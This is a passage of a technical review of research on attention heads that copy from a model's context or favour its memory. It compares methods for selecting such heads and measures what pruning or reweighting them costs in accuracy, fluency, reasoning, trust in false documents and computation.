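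Even within one answer, different heads copy at different steps. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) shows that this variation is largely predictable. Small classifiers given only the model's final internal vector predicted which heads were retrieving at that step, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86. A fixed list therefore averages over steps at which different heads matter, which may partly explain why Yu and colleagues' small batches gave different results.

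### Other scoring methods

Two sound methods can produce quite different lists of heads for the same model. Zhang and colleagues compared their query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the retrieval heads chosen by the original copying score. The lists shared 8 of the top 32 heads and 32 of the top 64.

Both overlaps are eight times what chance would give, and two random lists of 32 would share eight or more heads less than once in 100,000 tries. The methods evidently detect something in common, although Zhang and colleagues stress how different the lists are. Pruning the top 32 heads would still remove mostly different heads under each method. The choice of method matters because disabling the query-focused heads did far more damage to retrieval.

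*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares a copying score with a simpler stand-in based on where each head attends most. The Jaccard index between the lists of heads the two measures picked was 22% for a Qwen model and 47% for an OLMo model. For lists of equal length, this means they shared about 36% and 64% of their heads. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.54 for OLMo. A rank correlation would have meant little for Qwen, because 86% of its heads tied at a score of zero.

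The paper's main finding had the same direction under both methods, so a conclusion about retrieval heads as a group can hold even when the individual heads identified are different. The number of heads identified also varies with the texts used. With a threshold of 0.1, the simpler method labelled between 81 and 95 heads in OLMo as retrieval heads.

Methods agree least when they measure different kinds of effect. In Qwen3-8B, logit-contribution scoring and activation patching shared only two of their top ten heads, compared with the 0.09 or so expected by chance among the model's 1,152 heads. Only activation patching counts a head's influence on later layers, so an early head that mostly supplies information to later heads should score high on activation patching and low on logit contribution. We would therefore expect some of this disagreement even if both methods worked perfectly.

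### Other kinds of fact

Research on contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give tokens a higher probability when they appear in its prompt, has compared head lists across many kinds of fact. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced the term. For example, a model asked where Greece is gives "Asia" a higher probability if it has just read "Japan is in Asia". Even one random word becomes more likely as an answer when it is in the prompt. The effect involves the same tendency to reuse the prompt that a model needs to follow a document, although it isn't a knowledge conflict here, since the statement about Japan is true and has no bearing on Greece.

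The researchers used a learned mask to find heads in Llama-3.1-8B, running a separate search for each relation, such as a country and its capital. They found 36 heads for capitals and report that the lists were generally stable between runs. Adding an irrelevant statement raised the distracting city's average rank among the model's possible next tokens from 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the city ranked only 1,290th. The paper describes the heads as largely specific to each relation, although some of their effects carried over to other relations.

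*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* tests whether heads found for one relation are specific to it. It uses 19 relations in four families, which include attributes such as colour and categories such as kinds of animal. The researchers searched for heads on each relation, on each family and on a mixture of all the relations, and kept the top 80 each time. They then tested whether heads chosen for one relation also reduced distraction in another. The table shows the remaining effect as a percentage of the effect in the relation used for the search.

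| Model | Different family | Same family | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 76% | 100% |

The heads are only partly specific to the original relation. More than half of the effect carried over to unrelated kinds of fact, but it was still much stronger in the original relation. The difference between families is less certain, since in Llama the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of staying within a family only just excluded zero.

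The lists also overlapped. Of the 80 heads the mixed search found in Llama, an average of 40.25 were also in a family list and 32.84 in a list for a single relation, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. The mixed search included examples from every relation, which probably raised these figures somewhat.

The paper also reports that 75 of the 80 mixed-search heads appeared on at least one of the single-relation lists. This is weaker evidence than it looks. With 19 lists of 80 heads each, a given head has a 79% chance of appearing somewhere even if every list is random:

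$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{80}{1024}\right)^{19} \approx 0.79$$

Chance alone would therefore account for about 63 of the 80.

Disabling the heads gives better evidence that some are shared. The researchers measured recovery, the share of the lead the correct answer lost to the distraction that returns when the heads are disabled. A value of 1 means full recovery, and a higher value means the correct answer ends up further ahead than it was without the distraction.

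| 80 heads disabled in Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery |
|---|---|
| From the mixed search | 1.46 |
| From the search on the same relation | 1.40 |
| Most often found in single-relation searches | 1.35 |
| From the search on the same family | 1.31 |
| Next best for the family, excluding all mixed-search heads | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in single-relation searches | 0.08 |
| Random | −0.09 |

The heads that many searches found account for most of the effect. The researchers conclude that each list has a shared core and smaller parts that depend on the family and the relation. They got similar results when they repeated the main analyses in Mistral and Qwen.

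They also warn that a low overlap between lists does not by itself prove that the mechanisms are separate, because several heads may do the same work. Suppose 160 heads were interchangeable and each search kept 80 of them at random. Two lists would share only 40 heads on average, although both came from the same mechanism. The row with a recovery of 0.96 is a more extreme case, from the real model. That list shares no heads with the mixed-search list and still restores nearly all of the lost lead. This doesn't prove that the two lists work in the same way, because one could weaken the distracting answer while the other strengthened the correct one.

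The 2025 and 2026 results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Searches on different relations return partly different heads, and the heads they share account for much of the effect. It would also be useful to measure how much repeated searches on a single relation overlap. The 2026 researchers repeated their searches on eight relations with three random seeds, but compared the resulting effects instead of the lists of heads. If two runs on capitals shared only 50 of their 80 heads, an overlap of 40 between capitals and colours would be close to the most we could expect.

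We also don't know whether the heads that determine if a model follows a document or its memory have a similar core. PH3's uneven transfer from capitals to other facts would be consistent with one, and the same design with false statements in place of true ones would test for it.

### Other models

The number of a head, such as head 7 in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b, doesn't identify a matching head in another model. Swapping heads within a layer, along with their matrices, doesn't change what the model does, so a retrained copy could have the same head under another number. A head's function, its approximate depth, or the number or proportion of heads that do a job can still recur.

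Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures repeatedly from different random starting points, 50 times each for most of them and 5 times each for those the size of GPT-2 Small. To see whether a head recurred, they compared its attention weights on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another copy, and kept the best match. If $s(h, h')$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention weights of two heads, the stability of head $h$ over $N$ copies is

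$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{h' \in n} s(h, h')$$

where the sum runs over the other copies. In one model with eight layers, stability averaged about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Longer prompts made stability fall sharply, although the longest had only 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, a method that keeps the weights from growing too large, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well they predicted text.

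This is discouraging for work on knowledge conflicts, because the heads that researchers adjust are often in those middle layers. But the low scores may exaggerate the problem. Heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, so a close match is easy to find there, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. The score also doesn't measure what a head writes, and two heads with different attention patterns could promote the same answer. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream to be more stable than the heads, but they measured its stability differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

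Heads with the same function can appear in different positions in different models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds all began to develop heads that attend to the previous token after about 1,000 training steps. It measured the strongest such head in each copy, regardless of position. But attending to the previous token is a very basic skill, and how models choose "Warsaw" over "London" may vary more between copies.

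Further training changes the heads much less than training a new model from scratch. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* compares base models with descendants that had more general training, chat training or a conversion to a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward blocks. The heads' copying scores in base models and their descendants correlated above 0.8. A list of heads from a base model is therefore a sensible starting point for its chat version, but it needs testing on that version. In the CUB benchmark, pruning helped the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B follow false statements far more than it helped the Instruct version.

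The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which the paper attributes to differences in training. It could also be low because heads are numbered arbitrarily, even if both families had similar heads at similar depths.

Evidence across model sizes is thin. Yu and colleagues chose one memory head and one context head in each of three models:

| Model | Layers | Memory head's layer | Context head's layer | Factor for turning down the memory head |
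|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 15 | 19 | −0.7 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 32 | 17 | 17 | −2.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 35 | 25 | −6.8 |

Some of the paper's figures show the last context head in layer 29. All three memory heads are between half and three quarters of the way through the network, but so are two of the context heads, so depth can help narrow a search but can't be used to distinguish the two kinds. The scaling factors differ nearly tenfold and would need to be retuned for each model.

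Zhang and colleagues found useful query-focused heads in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used attention to rank passages from long chat histories and kept the top ten. Using only the chosen heads instead of all heads raised recall from 78.8% to 86.1% in the 3B model, from 85.3% to 91.8% in the 8B model and from 58.2% to 88.3% in the 70B model, where the gain was largest.

The number of retrieval heads may grow more slowly than the model. DeCoRe ranked heads by copying score, and in every model it examined the score fell below 0.1 just before the 50th head. It tested Llama 3 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the pattern holds for both, retrieval heads make up about 5% of the 1,024 heads in the smaller model but only 1% of the 5,120 in the larger one. A rule such as "prune 5% of the heads" could then remove many heads from the larger model that are not retrieval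 heads.

Newer models also share keys and values among groups of heads to save memory. Each head still has its own queries and its own part of the output matrix, so heads in one group can attend to different tokens and produce different outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all use this design, so the entrainment results show that such models can have a shared core. They don't show whether heads in the same group tend to be selected together. The PH3 results for Qwen can't show this either, because that search may have treated whole groups as single heads.

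Researchers have searched for these heads in open-weight models as large as Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and as recent as the OLMo-3.1 family, but the comparisons of head lists come from smaller models. Zhang and colleagues and the entrainment researchers compared lists in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that Bali and colleagues retrained had 124 million.

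## What do the interventions cost in accuracy, fluency and computation?

Jin and colleagues did not establish how pruning heads with PH3 affects a model's other abilities, and most later studies also test only the kind of prompt that their intervention is supposed to change. The few that test more broadly report results ranging from no measurable loss to severe damage.

### Plain questions

Li and colleagues tested each method on questions with no document and on questions whose document contradicts the model's memory. Their figures are for interventions that favour memory, with heads chosen using contradictions about capital cities. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on questions with no document about six kinds of fact.

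| Model | Unmodified | PH3 | JuNE (one run) | JuICE (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 77.0 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| StableLM 2 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 66.2 | 69.6 |

PH3 lowered Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and no other model's by more than 2. Gemma's accuracy on capitals, the subject used to choose the heads, fell from 94.1% to 84.3%. It fell much further on book authors (73.0% to 33.3%) and company founders (47.0% to 28.1%). This is strange, because the intervention was meant to make memorized answers more likely. Some of the pruned heads may help the model read the question, which it has to do with or without a document.

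Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how common conflicts are. If an intervention gains $G$ points on conflicts and loses $L$ points on plain questions, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of conflicts is above

$$\frac{L}{G + L}$$

In Gemma, PH3 gained 29.8 points on substitution conflicts and lost 16.9 on plain questions. Pruning would therefore produce a net gain only if more than 36% of the prompts contained a short false statement.

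JuICE appears to improve Llama 3 and StableLM 2 even without a conflict, but nearly all of the improvement comes from questions about book authors, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 86.5% for Llama 3 and from 6.3% to 56.2% for StableLM 2. On the other five kinds of fact, the average gains were 0.8 and 1.7 points. The unmodified Llama 3 scored 82.3% on book authors when Li and colleagues reworded the questions, so it could already produce most of the answers. JuICE may only have made it more likely to give a name straight after the original wording. Differences of a point or two mean little because three of the six sets have only about 200 questions.

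Li and colleagues don't report accuracy on questions asked without a document for interventions that favour the document. The loss of accuracy could easily be larger than for interventions that favour memory, since the heads removed are the ones that raise memorized answers. For example, the parametric heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues disabled mattered far more without a document than with one. The damage might therefore appear only when a system's search finds nothing or returns an irrelevant passage. PH3 showed such damage with irrelevant passages in the CUB benchmark.

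### Pruning most of a model's heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* seems to suggest that pruning can be almost free. The paper reports that removing redundant heads cut the number of training passages that three models could recite word for word by 44% to 94%, while the models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The measure of prediction is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. These are the results for GPT-2 XL when it received the first 32 tokens of each passage:

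| Version | Heads left | Perplexity on WikiText | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Redundant heads pruned | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| Random heads pruned | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

The random control is essential here. Random pruning stopped even more recitation, but it did so by ruining the model. (The published recitation counts for random pruning in GPT-2 XL are the same whether 729 or 558 heads are missing, so one set is probably a copying error.)

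The heads differ from those that PH3 removes because the search looked for heads the model could do without. It learned an on-off gate for each head by minimizing

$$J = \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h) + \max(0,\; \Delta - \log r)$$

The first term penalizes every head that stays on. In the second, $\Delta$ is the increase in prediction loss from switching heads off. This term penalizes any increase above a limit, which the researchers set to zero by choosing $r = 1$. The search could therefore remove a head only if perplexity stayed low, whereas PH3 has no such safeguard. A search for heads that oppose the document could also include the second term.

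The researchers also had a different aim, which was to stop word-for-word recitation, and they didn't test factual questions or documents. They measured each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, though on separate text. Searching on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, produced a different set of heads, so we don't know whether either pruned model would do well on both benchmarks.

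The remaining heads in GPT-2 XL also spread their attention much more widely, with average entropy on ordinary text rising from 1.30 to 3.43. A model may need sharper attention than that to pick out one name in a document, and a perplexity score might not reveal the problem.

### Fluency and instructions

Boosting attention can make the output less varied even when it makes the answer more accurate. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, measured both effects for SEKA, the method that edits the keys of highlighted tokens, and for their own variant of it. Their method removes directions that relevant and irrelevant text have in common, and it steers weaker heads less instead of leaving them out. It can also edit the value vectors. Qwen3-4B had to name a person's occupation from a highlighted biography:

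| Method | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.8% | 4.64 |
| SEKA | 90.9% | 3.68 |
| PRISM-Δ, keys only | 92.4% | 4.13 |
| PRISM-Δ, values only | 82.4% | 4.67 |

Fluency scores of this kind usually measure how varied the word pairs and triples are, so repetitive text scores low. PRISM-Δ lost about half as much fluency as SEKA and was slightly more accurate, so some of SEKA's loss was avoidable. Editing only the values did not reduce fluency, but it raised accuracy by just 2.6 points.

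More attention to an instruction doesn't always help a model follow it. In Li, Niu and colleagues' tests, the highlighted instruction was to replace "he" and "she" with "they". PASTA lowered Gemma3-12B's score from 93.9 to 68.5 and Qwen3-14B's from 98.4 to 91.0, although it raised Gemma3-4B's from 41.3 to 67.4. Steering only selected heads can prevent much of the damage. Qwen3-4B scored 93.1 unmodified. Steering it in random directions lowered its score to 90.4 when the researchers steered only the heads SEKA selects, and to 42.0 when they didn't select heads.

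*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a similar problem on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where PASTA's recommended strength made the model worse. That version of PASTA used 50 heads chosen from a few handwritten examples, so a proper search for heads might have given better results.

Small learned changes seem safer. Lee and colleagues' scaling factors barely changed exam scores. *From Interpretability to Performance* tested RetMask, which trains a model against a copy without its retrieval heads, on conversation, science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Most scores stayed level or rose. The paper doesn't attribute the increases to the retrieval heads, because this type of training can itself have general effects.

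Nobody has measured fluency in this way for PH3 or for Yu and colleagues' scaling of a single head. That scaling made most answers begin by repeating the sentence in the prompt, so repetition would be the first thing to check in longer answers.

### Reasoning in steps

A model that writes out its reasoning must keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. Removing the heads that copy from text can therefore impair its reasoning even on questions without a document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, masking these heads in Mistral-7B significantly impaired written-out reasoning on school mathematics, exam questions and MuSiQue. The model sometimes reasoned as though important facts were missing from the question.

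Gema and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning can lower a model's accuracy when its retrieval heads are masked. With only 20 retrieval heads masked, Llama-3-8B did worse on MuSiQue when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, with the documents provided in both cases. Without documents or written reasoning, masking 100 heads lowered its score from 7.4 to 5.6, which is a small drop in points but about a quarter of the original score.

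The same pattern appears in models that read images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking retrieval heads cut accuracy on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, far more than masking random heads did. On reasoning tests, the drop was larger when the model wrote out its steps. This may be partly because each extra word gives the masked model another chance to make an error.

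*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies other heads, which connect a model's internal reasoning with words in the language of its answer. With 25 of these heads masked, Qwen2.5-7B correctly calculated −9 in one example but couldn't match it to the right multiple-choice option. Masking the top 25 retrieval heads for that language didn't cause this kind of failure. A test that checks only whether a model can still find facts would miss such failures.

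These experiments remove heads that help a model use text, so they are most relevant to interventions that make a model rely more on memory. They don't show how reasoning is affected by pruning the heads that steer a model away from the document, though some heads may belong to both groups.

Interventions can have fewer side effects if they spare heads that the model also needs for other tasks. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) stops about 1% of a model's heads from attending to the context at the end of the prompt, after excluding heads involved in retrieval. Averaged over four tasks, this recovered 56.9% of the accuracy lost to distracting text. A broader intervention that included the shared heads recovered less. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* checks for side effects by testing its pruned models on prompts without a distractor and on simple tasks that require using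 the context. Pruning largely preserved performance on both.

### False documents

Every substitution experiment also tests how a model handles false text. On World Capital, PH3 made models follow the document more often, so they named the wrong capital more often. This was the purpose of the experiment, but a user who had unknowingly retrieved a false page would see it as a failure.

Models already often repeat false text from their context. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading misleading passages. They repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave another wrong answer 36.2% of the time and answered correctly only 4.3% of the time. With the right passage, they answered 53% to 73% of the same questions correctly.

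Larger models aren't reliably better at answering correctly when the prompt is misleading. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest scored much higher than the smallest on learning from examples in a prompt, at 72.3% against 44.9%. But when the prompt was misleading, 24.1% of its answers matched reality, slightly below the smallest model's 27.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%.

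A model's confidence may not reveal the problem either. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text often led the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones that it gave with high certainty.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) provides the clearest test of making a model rely more on its context. Its benchmark, GRACE, pairs the same question with different sets of supporting facts, some right and some wrong. Pham and Tran tested context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, a version that favours the context more strongly when the context changes the model's predictions more. The table covers 267 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B had learned the answer but received wrong facts.

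| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% |

All three gave the right answer in only 11% to 13% of cases. The plain model usually declined to answer, and the two decoding methods turned many of those refusals into errors. But when the facts were right, AdaCAD did best of all the methods tested. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 66.8, against 55.7 for the plain prompt.

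AdaCAD gained 11 points when the context was right and lost about 50 when it was wrong. By the formula for plain questions, about 82% of contexts would have to be right for the gains to offset the losses. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions, and the loss would probably be smaller on facts the model didn't know.

Pham and Tran also give a general argument. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right, and let $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ be a method's scores on right and wrong contexts. If the method always follows the same rule, its expected score is

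$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

This is a straight line, and which rule is best can depend on $\pi$. They didn't test changes to attention heads, but pruning a fixed list of heads is a fixed rule in this sense.

AdaCAD pushes a model harder towards the context when the two disagree more, but the size of the disagreement was almost no help in telling which was right. When the facts in the context were wrong, the average push was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't. A classifier that switches on a head intervention during conflicts would have the same problem.

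Pham and Tran's own system has the model write down what it knows, then weighs this against the context using the user's estimate of $\pi$. In the same 267 cases, it was right 32.2% of the time and wrong 16.5%. A simple equivalent for head interventions would be to turn them on only for sources the user trusts.

*Task Matters* (2025) warns that blindly following the context could be especially harmful when one model evaluates another's work, because the text the evaluator reads may be what it should be checking.

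### Time and memory

Pruning and fixed scaling add no computation when the model answers, because we can multiply a head's slice of the output matrix by the scaling factor in advance. Lee and colleagues do this with the factors they learn for SEAL. Learning them for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor with inputs of 31,000 tokens. But because the change is then stored in the model's weights, it affects every prompt, including those where it does harm.

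Finding the heads can take far more computation. PASTA's search needs one run for every combination of head and example, or about 4.1 million runs for 1,024 heads and 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. On a model of that size, JuICE needs about 12,300 runs for each multiple it tests, because it uses only four examples, each in three versions. Both searches happen once per model.

JuICE's larger overhead comes later. Li and colleagues say it may slightly slow the model and use more memory, but JuICE runs the model twice for every prompt. For 20 heads in Llama 3 8B and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the saved outputs take up only about 20 megabytes at two bytes per number. But to generate a long answer efficiently, the model must also keep a second set of keys and values, which takes about 520 megabytes.

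Context-aware decoding also needs a second run, but that run leaves out the document. For a 4,000-token document and a 20-token question, the second run processes 20 extra tokens, compared with 4,020 for JuICE. DeCoRe has the same disadvantage as JuICE because its pruned copy processes the whole prompt.

Attention reweighting methods that edit the finished weights can't use *FlashAttention* (2022) in its standard form. FlashAttention processes the weights in blocks without ever storing the full set, which saves memory and makes attention two to four times faster. The full set is large because each head computes a weight for every pair of tokens. A prompt of 128,000 tokens produces about 16 billion weights per head, or 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ge and colleagues list PASTA as incompatible with FlashAttention because it edits the finished weights, and they also list a method that adds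 a bias before the softmax.

Li, Niu and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-8B, using prompts that averaged 4,362 tokens. The memory figures are for ten prompts processed at once. AdaSEKA is a version of SEKA that combines several sets of directions to suit each question.

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
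| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |

PASTA nearly tripled the running time and almost doubled the memory use. SEKA avoids this overhead by editing the keys before the model computes any attention weights. In a separate test on different hardware, PRISM-Δ took 26% longer than the unmodified model and used almost no extra memory, so its better fluency comes with a modest slowdown.

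### A test protocol

A fair test of a head intervention would measure these costs along with the gains:

1. Choose the heads and the strength on one dataset, then keep them fixed on others. Use several wordings of each question, and include a one-sentence instruction as a baseline.
2. Repeat the test with several random sets of heads. Each set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set and use the same scaling factor.
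3. Compare methods at strengths that do equal harm. For example, raise each method's strength until accuracy on plain questions falls by one point, then compare the gains on conflicts.
4. Test every method on the five kinds of input in the table below, and report answers that match neither source separately.
5. Test long answers, written-out reasoning and instruction-following on tasks that played no part in choosing the heads.
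6. Measure time and memory against an unmodified model that uses fast attention code.

| Document | What to measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy compared with the unmodified model | Lost knowledge |
| True, and in line with memory | Accuracy compared with the unmodified model | General damage |
| True, but newer than the model's memory | How often the model gives the new answer | Failure to follow the document |
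| False | How often the model repeats the false answer | Misplaced trust |
| Irrelevant | How often the model keeps its original answer | Indiscriminate copying |

The third step needs more questions than most of these studies used. If an intervention switches 5% of the answers between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$ for $n$ questions. That is 1.6 points with 200 questions, which is too large to detect a one-point loss, and 0.3 points with 5,000.
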